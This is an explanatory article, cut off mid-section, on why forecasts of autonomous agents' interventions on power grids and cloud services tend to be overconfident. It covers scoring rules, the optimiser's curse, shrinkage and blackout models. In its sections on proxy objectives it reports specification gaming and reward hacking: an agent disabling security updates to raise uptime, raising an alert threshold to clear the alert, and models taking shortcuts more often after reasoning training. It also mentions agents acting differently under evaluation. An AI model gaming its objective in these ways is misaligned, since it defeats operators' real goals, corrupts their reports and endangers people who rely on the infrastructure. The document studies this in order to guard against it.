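# Predictive overconfidence when deploying autonomous agents on critical infrastructure

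## What is being predicted and how forecasts are scored

Predictive overconfidence in deploying autonomous agents is the tendency to expect an agent's actions to turn out better than they do. It matters most on critical infrastructure, systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety or the economy, such as power, water, transport, communications and the major cloud services. An operator who lets an agent switch a power line or restart a server without asking first relies on a prediction, written down or not, that the agent will do what it should and leave the system no worse off.

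*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses the European Union's definition of critical infrastructure, which defines it by function as assets or systems, physical or virtual, that are essential to health, safety, security and economic or social well-being. A 2022 EU directive lists eleven sectors, including energy, drinking water, banking, space, food and digital infrastructure. Digital infrastructure includes the cloud platforms where agents now do most of their unsupervised work.

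An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Most current agents are built around a large language model. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle they run through. The agent observes the state of its environment, reasons about what to do, issues a command or uses a tool, and stores the result in memory, then repeats these steps until a stopping condition holds. Conventional automation follows rules that an engineer wrote in advance, such as a relay opening a circuit when the current passes a set limit, so the engineer can state beforehand what it will do. An agent can put together a sequence of actions that nobody wrote, so its developers have to forecast its behaviour.

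An intervention is an action that changes a running system, such as switching a line, replacing a router or deleting a server environment. Reading a log is not an intervention. This distinction is useful because people in the energy business use the word "agent" loosely. According to Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a German article on grid operation, the German Energy Agency uses the word for software components that cooperate by fixed rules, while Germany's information security office uses it for language-model software that acts without a person confirming each step. Haufe distinguishes systems by their access rights, that is, whether they can only read data or can also write it.

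### Where agents act and where they only advise

In late 2026 agents intervene mainly on cloud platforms. Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent, named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. According to Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), the agent works across more than 3,000 of the company's internal services and has processed over 1.5 million incidents, resolving "up to 50%" of them without a person. That percentage is the vendor's own upper limit, and Microsoft does not define "resolved". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, put a competing product, AWS DevOps Agent, on general release on 31 March 2026. AWS (2026) advertises that the product resolves and prevents incidents, and its engineering blog describes an agent that proposes or applies fixes.

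Azure SRE Agent can be set either to propose a change and wait for an administrator to approve it (review mode) or to make the change and report it afterwards (autonomous mode). Microsoft's *Run modes* documentation recommends review mode for production systems and critical infrastructure, but each new incident response plan starts in autonomous mode unless someone changes the setting.

Other cloud agents only diagnose problems. GeekWire reported in 2026 on a Microsoft agent that leaves restarting resources and changing configurations to people. *SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, describes a system that Microsoft runs in production to troubleshoot its cloud databases. The system searches a map of faults and diagnostic steps learned from more than 1,300 past incidents, and its database queries are read-only.

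Power companies are more cautious. Haufe reports that the Fraunhofer institute IOSB-AST has an agent for grid control rooms that, in pilots, reads data and runs fixed analysis tools but writes nothing. At Duke Energy, a large US utility, agents prepare data for studies of whether the grid can take a new power plant, and engineers make all the final decisions, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, likewise describes machine learning as a source of recommendations for control-room staff. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* summarises an International Energy Agency survey in which 23% of grid operators reported using AI in daily operations, compared with 70% for asset management and planning. The main example of daily use was load forecasting, which is not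 an intervention.

China may have gone further. *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes a platform that handles forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading for a 10-gigawatt base of hydropower, wind and solar plants in Sichuan. Dispatch is an intervention because it means deciding which plants run and how hard. Xinhua does not say whether a person approves the orders. Outside power and cloud computing, driverless cars steer without anyone approving each manoeuvre, and AI adjusts the cooling in some data centres.

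This picture is partial because US utilities have seldom had to disclose what AI they run. In September 2026, New York's regulator voted to make utilities there report on their AI twice a year. State officials described the order as one of the first of its kind in the country, and said the uses they knew of were mostly inspections, outage modelling and customer service (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). In October, Connecticut's attorney general complained that utilities use AI to an extent the public cannot see (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026).

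### Three forecasts

In Microsoft's example of a request in review mode, a web service has slowed down because it is short of memory. The agent proposes to restart it and adds that this may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. An administrator can approve or deny the request.

That one small intervention involves three forecasts. The agent's developer forecast that it would respond to a slow service with a sensible fix such as a restart, and would not, for example, delete the service and build a new one. The service's operator forecasts how the restart will affect the system, including everything that depends on the service. The agent forecasts its own success, here giving a range of 30 to 60 seconds but no probability.

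These forecasts can fail separately, and the errors combine. Suppose the agent has a 95% chance of picking the intended action, and that action has a 95% chance of working. The chance that both happen is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. An unintended action may also work, which slightly raises the overall chance of success. An operator who has studied only the restart, and assumes the agent will choose correctly, will expect 95%, which is about five points too high.

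The developer bases its forecast on tests run before release. Al-Refai and colleagues find a mismatch between benchmark tests and the requirements of real operation in all four fields they survey, which include power systems and communication networks. They also warn that errors can accumulate as an agent repeats its loop. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time.

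In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), six national cyber security agencies (two from the United States and one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) give several reasons to doubt that anyone can fully assess an agent's security risks before deployment. Complex models that interact with real systems can behave in ways their creators did not foresee, including specification gaming, where an agent meets the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose. An agent may change its behaviour during an evaluation, and the same prompt can lead to different actions on different occasions. Many evaluation methods are sensitive to small changes in wording and capture only some of the conditions of real use. The agencies conclude that such gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

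The agencies advise that, until the methods mature, organisations should "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly", begin with low-risk tasks, and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They report no failure rates and focus more on security than on everyday reliability, so their guidance is a reason to be very uncertain about the developer's forecast but doesn't show how much to correct it. The agencies want agents used only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but they open by observing that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence.

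An operator's forecast usually comes from experience or from a simulation of the system. Detailed grid simulations are slow, and *Generative artificial intelligence for the power grid*, from the US national laboratory NLR, describes a faster substitute. Its surrogate models learn from measurements and past simulations how control actions relate to voltage, equipment loading, outage risk and recovery, and can then quickly estimate outcomes across many more scenarios. This adds a second source of error, since the simulation may differ from the grid and the surrogate from the simulation. NLR keeps detailed simulation and human review in the process for reasons like this. Extra speed also doesn't solve a problem that Sharma and Pursiainen raise, which is that models that learn from historical data handle normal variation but often cannot represent cascading failures, in which each broken part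 overloads or disconnects others.

The agent's forecast of its own success matters because some safeguards depend on it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and hand over to a person in uncertain situations. That works only if an agent is less confident in actions that will fail than in those that will succeed.

### Why forecasts of interventions are hard to check

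A forecast of river flow is easy to check. A manager at the Sichuan power base told Xinhua that AI had raised the accuracy of inflow forecasts by around 5 percent. The company can measure this improvement because it can observe the actual inflow regardless of what was forecast.

Nobody can observe both what happens after an intervention and what would have happened without it. In Microsoft's example of autonomous mode, the agent restarts a slow service and reports that memory usage is now normal. The restart may have fixed the problem, or demand may have fallen at the same moment and the service would have recovered anyway.

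An agent's success rate can greatly overstate the effect of its actions. Suppose an agent restarts 100 slow services and 90 are healthy ten minutes later. If 60 would have recovered unaided, the restarts added only 30, a third of the success the agent can report. Operators also tend to intervene when a system is at its worst, when some recovery is likely anyway. Checking the service after ten minutes is enough to score the forecast "the service will be healthy in ten minutes", but scoring "the restart will fix the service" requires a comparison with similar services that nobody restarted, preferably ones picked at random.

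The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for that comparison. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) draws on experience as a reliability engineer at Anthropic, where the company's language model, Claude, helps with live incidents. Claude is very good at reading logs but still struggles to tell causation from correlation when looking for the root cause of a fault.

Claims of prevention are even harder to verify, because if AWS's agent prevents an incident, there is no incident to observe. Human approval also limits the evidence, since nobody learns whether a denied proposal would have worked. The record then covers only actions that a person already thought promising, so an agent that did well under review may do worse once it acts without approval. Microsoft advises customers to watch its agent's recommendations for two to four weeks and then switch the kinds they consistently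 approve to autonomous mode. This trial shows how often administrators agree with the agent. To learn whether the actions worked, someone must also record what happened after each approval.

An outcome needs a definition before anyone can score a forecast of it. In March 2026 Microsoft reported that agents had "mitigated" more than 35,000 incidents across its own services, and in April it gave the same count for incidents "handled autonomously". Mitigating an incident means reducing or stopping its harm, but an agent might handle one by writing a diagnosis and passing it to an engineer. A forecast of 90% success could be accurate under one description and badly wrong under the other.

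### Measures of a forecast

A forecaster can be overconfident by giving success a higher probability than its actual frequency, or by giving a range that is too narrow. Suppose an agent predicts with 90% confidence that a restart will take 30 to 60 seconds. If only 60% of restarts fall inside that range, it is too narrow, even if its midpoint is accurate.

Calibration, the basic property of probability forecasts, is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events that a forecaster gives an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time. Discrimination is a separate property, the ability to give successes higher probabilities than failures. The base rate is how often an outcome occurs across a set of comparable cases, and it is the natural benchmark for a forecaster.

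The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, responds to calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of success the forecaster gave for case $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the case succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

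Suppose an operator gives each of ten changes a 90% chance of success, and seven succeed. The overconfidence is 90 minus 70, or 20 percentage points. Each success contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the Brier score, which is the average, is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. A constant forecast of 70% would have scored (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 20-point error. The operator scored no better than a constant forecast of 50%, which also gives 0.25.

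Researchers who want calibration alone often use expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the forecasts into groups, or bins, by stated probability, take the gap between average forecast and success rate in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{o}_b\right|$$

The table applies these measures to the same ten changes. Its last row adds a forecaster who can partly tell the changes apart.

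| Forecast for the ten changes | Average forecast minus success rate | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | +20 points | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 50% for all | −20 points | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 90% for six (all succeed), 40% for four (one succeeds) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

ECE is the same for a forecaster who is 20 points too high and one who is 20 points too low, so identifying overconfidence requires the signed difference in the second column. A low ECE also doesn't make a forecast useful. The constant 70% forecast has a perfect ECE but doesn't help an operator choose which changes to hold back, while the forecaster in the last row is less well calibrated but far more informative. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of discrimination alone. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher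 forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Any constant forecast scores 0.5, and the forecaster in the last row scores about 0.93.

A Brier score also means little without the base rate. If 97% of routine changes succeed, a constant forecast of 97% scores 0.029. A score of 0.05 looks excellent beside the figures in the table but is worse than the score of that constant forecast. In practice the operator has to estimate the base rate from earlier cases and judge which cases are comparable, whether all restarts, restarts of this service, or restarts of this service under heavy load.

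Ten changes is also a very small sample. If the 90% forecasts were right and the changes independent, there would still be about a 7% chance of seven or fewer successes. Under the same assumptions, seventy or fewer successes in a hundred would be very unlikely.

The failures that matter most on critical infrastructure are rare, and the Brier score is poor at detecting errors in forecasts of rare events. Suppose an operator puts the risk of failure at 0.1% for each of many switching actions, and the true rate is 1%. The operator has understated the risk tenfold, yet the expected Brier score is 0.00998, compared with 0.00990 for a correct forecast. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, makes the error much easier to detect because it is about 25% worse than for a correct forecast. Both scores count a failed restart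 and a regional blackout as one failure each. Building a record also takes a long time, because even with no failures an operator needs about 3,000 independent actions to rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 0.1%.

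## Why optimisation makes forecasts too favourable

Forecasts of individual actions may be too hopeful or too gloomy, and over many actions these errors can cancel out. An optimiser compares many possible actions and carries out the one with the best score. This favours actions that look better than they are, so the errors no longer cancel. The score may also leave out part of what the operators want, the chosen plan may suit only the forecast conditions, and people may respond in ways that undo its benefit. Each of these four mechanisms can operate without the others, so a developer who removes one still has to deal with the rest.

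### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an agent has to relieve an overloaded power line. It simulates ten switching plans and estimates how many megawatts each would take off the line. The simulator is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero for any given plan. The agent then carries out the plan with the highest estimate. On average, that plan takes less off the line than the simulator predicted.

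Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect. The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in two steps. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ its estimate. Let $w$ be the option with the highest estimate (the winner) and $b$ the option that is really best. Then

$$V_w-\mu_w \;\ge\; V_w-\mu_b \;\ge\; V_b-\mu_b$$

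The left-hand inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than $b$, and the right-hand one because no option has a higher estimate than $w$. The last term is the error for one fixed option, so it averages zero. The winner's error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever errors can change which option wins.

The size of the bias depends on the errors and on the number of options. If all the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 with two options, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. In the power-line example, suppose the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 10 megawatts and none of the ten plans has any effect. The winning plan's estimate will still average 15.4 megawatts. With a hundred useless plans, it will average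 25.1 megawatts, so a faster computer that lets the agent compare more plans also makes its forecast worse.

Forecasts also become too favourable when developers choose among agents by test score. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of an agent on 20 test incidents each, and every version has a true success rate of 80%. The best version will pass about 93% of its tests on average, so a developer who reports that figure overstates the agent's success rate by about 13 points. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested ten agent configurations on 20 tasks that required the agent to repair a broken cloud application. The best passed 64.3% of its trials. That figure is probably a little high as a forecast for the same configuration on new incidents, though not by much if the ten really differ in ability.

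The optimiser's curse is weaker when the options share the same errors. If all ten switching plans rely on the same forecast of electricity demand, an error in that forecast raises or lowers every estimate together and doesn't affect which plan looks best. A shared error can still do a lot of damage. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (2026) describes a simulation of Brazil's power system, which depends on rivers. Under a policy based on optimistic forecasts of river flow, the system switched to fuel-burning plants too late, then had to use the most expensive ones and cut off some customers. Over five years, the policy's average operating cost was about seven times that of the alternative. Even a perfect correction for the optimiser's curse would not have removed this bias, because it was in the input forecasts.

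### Shrinkage and what it assumes

Real options are seldom all equally good. Suppose the true effects of the ten plans also vary, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 (in units of 10 megawatts). Each estimate is then the sum of a true effect and an error, each with a variance of 1, so the estimates have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The expected value of the highest of the ten estimates is 1.54 × 1.41, or 2.18. Because true effects and errors vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any high estimate, so the plan with the highest estimate has an expected true effect of 1.09.

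So the agent forecasts 21.8 megawatts and gets 10.9. It still chose well, since a plan picked at random would have delivered an average of zero.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution that describes how good such options usually are. If true values are normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the corrected estimate is

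$$\hat{\mu}_i = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V_i-m)$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the mean. In the example the fraction is one half, so 2.18 becomes 1.09, which removes the bias. The correction still works after selection because $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the average true value of all options that would get the estimate $V_i$. The agent chooses using only the estimates, so knowing which option it chose adds no further information about that option's true value.

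Shrinkage can change which plan ranks first, but only when the estimates have errors of different sizes. Suppose plans relieve a line by 45 megawatts on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Plan A has an estimate of 60 megawatts from a rough simulation with a standard error of 20, and plan B has an estimate of 50 from a detailed simulation with a standard error of 2. Shrinkage lowers A's estimate to about 46 and B's to about 49, so B becomes the better choice.

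All of this assumes that someone knows $m$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian solution by asking where those distributions come from. A company that has run thousands of similar trials can estimate them from its records, but a grid operator planning for a storm unlike any in its data cannot.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested shrinkage on 167 online experiments at Meta. Meta had repeated each experiment on a new sample, so the estimates could be compared with something close to the true effect. Uniform shrinkage reduced the average error by 12%, and a version that shrinks extreme results less reduced it by 21%. But in simulations where the true effects included many more extreme values than the normal prior allowed for, uniform shrinkage did worse than no correction.

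They also point out that shrinkage alone is not enough when experimenters test one change many times and keep only the tests that passed. The estimates from those tests need a further correction for that selection. An operator who reruns a simulation of a single switching plan until it looks safe has the same problem.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections in simulated experiments and found that none was best in every case. Cross-fitting, which picks the winner with one part of the data and estimates its value with another, did well when the options were alike. The uncorrected estimate did best when the options differed widely, and it was good at picking the winner even where it overstated the winner's value. Corrections usually make an estimate noisier, so an operator may get a fair forecast that is too imprecise to show whether the new plan beats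 the existing one.

### Proxy objectives

The switching example assumed that the operator's real goal is to take megawatts off the line. Usually a developer can give an agent only a proxy objective, a measurable goal in place of the real one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. If updates take five minutes a month, disabling them raises uptime from 99.99% to 100%. It also makes the system easier to attack, but a forecast based on uptime won't reflect this.

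This is specification gaming, also called reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping types. In the first, the reward itself is flawed, as with uptime. In the second, the reward is reasonable but a gap in the environment lets the agent bypass the task. For example, a cloud agent assigned to clear an alert might find that it has permission to raise the alert's threshold.

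Some tests of cloud-repair agents use proxies of this kind. According to Fu and colleagues, ITBench counts an incident as mitigated when its alert clears, and AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is up afterwards. Incident-Arena is stricter: it keeps sending traffic for three minutes after the agent has finished, then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent stayed within its permitted scope and left protected data intact. These checks are meant to catch shortcuts such as emptying a queue of waiting requests or turning off the traffic. One of its failure categories covers repairs that worked when the agent declared the job done but not afterwards, which a developer who stopped measuring at that declaration would count as successes.

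Harder optimisation usually widens the gap between proxy and goal, as the selection example shows in a mild form. Increasing the number of plans from ten to a hundred raises the forecast from 2.18 to 3.55 and the true value from 1.09 to 1.77. The gap grows by more than half, but the extra search is worthwhile because the true value also rises.

Suppose one possible action in a thousand is a loophole that outscores every legitimate action and does harm. An agent that samples ten actions finds one about 1% of the time, compared with 63% for an agent that samples a thousand. As an agent samples more actions, it at first mostly finds better legitimate ones and later mostly finds loopholes, so the true result can rise and then fall while the score keeps rising.

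OpenAI researchers measured a curve of this shape in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They optimised a model's answers against a learned scoring model and judged the results with a second, larger scoring model that stood in for human judgement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out how far the data behind a proxy can support optimisation. In their model the improvement in true reward, $\Delta$, has an upper limit:

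$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, $M$ is the number of human or machine comparisons used to train the proxy, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. $K$ measures how far optimisation has moved the system's behaviour from where it started. Choosing the best of $n$ answers gives $K = \ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 8.0 for 8,192. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, more optimisation can't improve the results further and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

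Because of that logarithm, improving a proxy takes much more data. Aouad and colleagues raised the number of comparisons in their experiments from 600 to 300,000, and the peak improvement closely followed the square root of the logarithm, which rises by only 40% over that range. They conclude that optimising against a reward model resembles choosing among random normal draws using noisy information, which is another case of the optimiser's curse. Their judge was a large AI model and the tasks were written answers, so the numbers don't apply to a power grid, but the reasoning about limited data should apply as long as the agent's score comes from a learned model.

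*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) identifies a case where a faulty proxy is harmless. If the proxy overstates the value of every action by the same amount, it still ranks the actions correctly, and the agent chooses as it would have with the true goal. The forecast is too high by a constant, which operators can measure and subtract. Errors that differ between actions are dangerous because they can change which action the agent chooses.

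Wahi also warns that a small change in behaviour isn't necessarily safe, because a loophole may lie close to what the system already does. In one production system, automatically revising an agent's instructions raised its pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised instructions had the agent use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision in identifying defects didn't change.

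Some evidence suggests that current training methods make agents more prone to this. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings that each offered a tempting shortcut, such as logging an invalid sale to reach a quota. They compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for reaching verifiably correct answers. Every model took the shortcut more often after this training, by 32% to 170%. The increase was far larger in coding tasks than in others, which matters for cloud agents because they work largely through code.

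Increasing a model's reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models with adjustable effort exploited the environments more at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Explicit instructions not to exploit the environment greatly reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. The researchers mostly tested models from 2025 and deliberately made the shortcuts easy, so the measured rates are a poor guide to how often a current agent would do this on a live system.

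### Fragility outside the expected conditions

Even with the right goal and accurate estimates, an optimiser can leave a system more fragile than forecast. Suppose a utility has eight repair crews to divide between a coastal and an inland district, and an outage lasts 12 hours divided by the number of crews in the district. In past years 90% of outages were on the coast. The split that minimises the average outage length is six crews on the coast and two inland, which gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6, or 2.4 hours. An even split gives 3 hours.

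Then the weather changes and 90% of outages are inland. The average outage under the optimised plan is now 5.6 hours, more than twice the forecast of 2.4 hours. Under the even split it is still 3 hours. Optimisation shortened the average outage by 20% in the expected conditions but made it much longer in the others, and the forecast covers only the expected conditions.

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle described this pattern in 1999 and called it "highly optimized tolerance". Their best-known example is a model forest in which sparks land more often in some places than in others. A designer who knows where sparks usually land leaves firebreaks between the trees to keep as much timber as possible after fires. The optimised forest is dense and loses little to the sparks it was designed for, but it can lose huge areas if sparks land elsewhere or a firebreak has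 a flaw. The sizes of its fires roughly follow a power law, so very large fires are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution. A record that happens to contain no large fire will therefore make the forest look safer than it is.

*Uncertainty-aware Power System Planning via Gradient Descent* (2026) planned investments in a power system with a conventional optimiser that ignored errors in daily forecasts, then simulated a year of operation on new data. With a target of 30% renewable energy, the system reached 30%, but with targets of 40%, 50% and 60% it reached 39%, 45% and 52%. The optimiser had invested too little in flexible resources because they have no use when forecasts are perfect. The shortfall grew with the target, as one would expect if higher targets use up the slack that absorbs errors.

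*Stochastic Optimization Approaches for an Operating Room and Anesthesiologist Scheduling Problem* (2022) reports that hospital schedules optimised to minimise average cost sometimes cost more than twice their forecast when simulated. Schedules optimised to account for bad cases exceeded their forecasts by much less.

### When people and other agents react

In the repair-crew example, the weather changed by itself. But people and other agents also respond to an intervention, which can change the conditions its forecast depends on. The Lucas critique, made by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is that statistical relationships from one period are an unreliable guide to a new policy, because people will adjust their behaviour once the policy is in force.

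In a simplified example, an agent directs traffic between a main road that always takes 30 minutes and a side route that takes 20. It forecasts that drivers who switch to the side route will save 10 minutes, but every hundred who switch add a minute to that route. If each minute of forecast saving attracts 50 drivers, 500 switch and each saves only 5 minutes. The agent lowers its forecast to 5 minutes, so next time 250 drivers switch and each saves 7.5. After a few more rounds, about 333 drivers switch and each saves about 6.7 minutes, which matches the forecast.

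If each minute of forecast saving attracts 150 drivers, the forecasts never settle. The first forecast sends 1,500 drivers onto the side route, which then takes 35 minutes. The agent stops recommending it, the route empties, and the data again show a 10-minute saving. Each time the agent recommends the side route, the drivers who take it lose 5 minutes instead of saving the forecast 10.

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and three colleagues analysed such loops in general under the name "performative prediction". They proved that a model repeatedly retrained on data it influences will stabilise if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, but may not otherwise. A stable model's forecasts match the results it produces, but it isn't necessarily the best model available.

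An optimiser tends to pick options that look good because nobody has responded to them yet, such as an empty road. Responses don't always make outcomes worse than forecast; customers who use less power when the price rises help a grid operator. Equipment can respond too. *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty* (2025) covers planned power shutoffs in the wildfire season, where the choice of which lines to switch off alters the risk of outages. On a small test grid, plans that simply minimised expected cost were often the least robust to outages they had not been optimised for.

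Wahi describes a cycle in which a system exploits a flaw in its evaluator, the developers repair the evaluator, and the next round of optimisation adapts to the repair. A pass rate measured before the repair then no longer applies to the current evaluator or the current agent.

### When the bias is small

Not every optimised forecast is badly wrong. The size of the optimiser's curse depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between options. The table uses the same model as before, with true values that have a standard deviation of 1.

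| Standard deviation of errors | Best of ten: estimate | Best of ten: true value | Bias, best of ten | Bias, best of a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.55 | 1.53 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 4.49 |

When errors are a tenth as large as the real differences between options, the winner's estimate is only about 1% too high, so a correction is hardly worth making. Searching a hundred options instead of ten then adds only 0.01 to the bias. But when errors are twice as large as the real differences, four fifths of the winner's apparent value is noise.

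Large differences between options reduce the bias for the same reason. Smith and Winkler calculated the bias for three options whose true values are equally spaced and whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse" (2007) puts it at 0.85 when the options are equal, 0.54 when the spacing is 1 and 0.07 when the spacing is 3, at which point the best option is chosen 98% of the time. Their original figures were too low, with a bias of 0.22 for a spacing of 1, so the bias shrinks more slowly with spacing than they first reported.

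Having plenty of data from a stable system has a similar effect. In the setting studied in *A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (2020), the forecast cost of the optimiser's chosen plan converges to the true minimum as data accumulate. The real cost still exceeds the forecast about half the time, as one should expect from an unbiased forecast.

Much of a power grid fits this description. Engineers know the physics of current in a transmission line very well, and conventional optimisers have scheduled power plants for decades. Grid operators usually require that the grid keep working under the resulting schedule after the sudden loss of any one major component. The errors are small, the objective is close to what the operators want, and the limits are explicit. An agent that uses a verified simulator to choose among a few switching plans benefits from these conditions.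 An agent that writes its own repair for an unfamiliar cloud fault has far more possible actions and a much poorer model of their effects.

### Optimisers within hard limits

Specialists in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, take that history as a reason to keep using optimisers but restrict them. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues argue in *Assured Autonomy* (2026) that an agent needs more formal structure around it as its authority grows. They distinguish limits on content, such as a required style or preference, from structural limits, such as the capacity of a line or the balance of flows in a network. An action that breaks a structural limit may be physically impossible or unsafe, however good it looks otherwise.

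Instructions in a prompt are not enforceable. In experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, some exploitation remained despite explicit warnings. A penalty in the objective isn't a limit either. An agent that loses ten points for overloading a line will overload it whenever it forecasts a gain of more than ten, and optimisation inflates those forecasts. A separate program can reject any command that would exceed the line's capacity, whatever the agent forecasts.

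The separate program still depends on measurements, and errors in them can bring back the optimiser's curse. Suppose a line has a limit of 100 megawatts and estimates of its load have errors with a standard deviation of 2 megawatts. A plan that runs the line at an estimated 100 megawatts will overload it about half the time. Keeping estimates below 96 cuts that to about 2% for a single plan. But if the agent compares ten plans that would load the line equally and picks the one with the lowest estimate, the true load will exceed that estimate by 3.1 megawatts on average, which uses up most of the 4-megawatt margin. An operator therefore has to set the margin according to how many plans the agent compares, or check the chosen plan with a second simulation whose errors are independent.

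Robust optimisation builds such caution into the choice of plan. The optimiser considers a set of plausible probability distributions, rather than a single forecast, and picks the plan with the lowest worst-case expected cost. *From Data to Decisions* (2017) defines out-of-sample disappointment as the probability that a plan's true expected cost exceeds its predicted cost. Reducing this probability requires a more pessimistic prediction, so a robust plan can perform worse if the original forecast was right. In the repair-crew example, an even split raises the average outage from 2.4 to 3 hours if the old weather pattern continues. In the renewable-energy study, however, plans that allowed for forecast errors cost more to build but less to run, and their total cost was 0.09% lower.

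Dai and colleagues present a design and a research agenda but don't test whether agents inside such limits fail less often. Hard limits also cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. A rule against disabling security updates, for example, blocks only that shortcut. In an emergency, the limits may rule out every action that would work, so the design includes monitoring and a fallback in which a named person takes over.

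## What simulated grids and groups of agents show

Operators can't switch lines on a live grid just to see what fails, so engineers study large failures in simulation. Most blackout models contain no AI, and the best-known attempt to add it uses a crude substitute. These models are therefore better evidence of how a forecast can go wrong than of how often it does.

### How a blackout model works

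*Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) describes OPA, a model that simulates a transmission grid (the high-voltage network that carries power over long distances) on two timescales.

The fast part simulates a single cascade. A few lines fail at random. The program then recalculates how much each power plant should produce, and cuts off customers only if there is no alternative. Any line that becomes overloaded may also fail, with a fixed probability. The program repeats these calculations until no more lines fail. The size of the blackout is the total demand cut off.

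The slow part changes the grid between cascades. Demand grows by a small fixed percentage each round, which uses up spare capacity. After a blackout, the program slightly raises the limits of the lines involved, and it adds generation when reserves run low. These upgrades eventually balance the growth in demand. In one example, the average line settled at about 70% of its limit.

Most of the simulated blackouts are small, but the distribution of sizes has a heavy tail, which means that very large ones are much more common than they would be under a normal or exponential distribution. Over a wide range, the probability of a blackout of size $s$ follows a power law:

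$$p(s) \propto s^{-\alpha}$$

In OPA $\alpha$ is about 1.6. Real blackouts in North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China give values between 1.3 and 2.0.

With $\alpha = 1.6$, about 25% of blackouts are more than ten times the minimum size and about 6% are more than a hundred times. An exponential distribution with the same 25% figure would put the chance of exceeding a hundred times the minimum at about one in four million. According to Dobson and colleagues, standard risk analyses that treat failures as independent imply an exponential distribution, and therefore a negligible risk of large blackouts.

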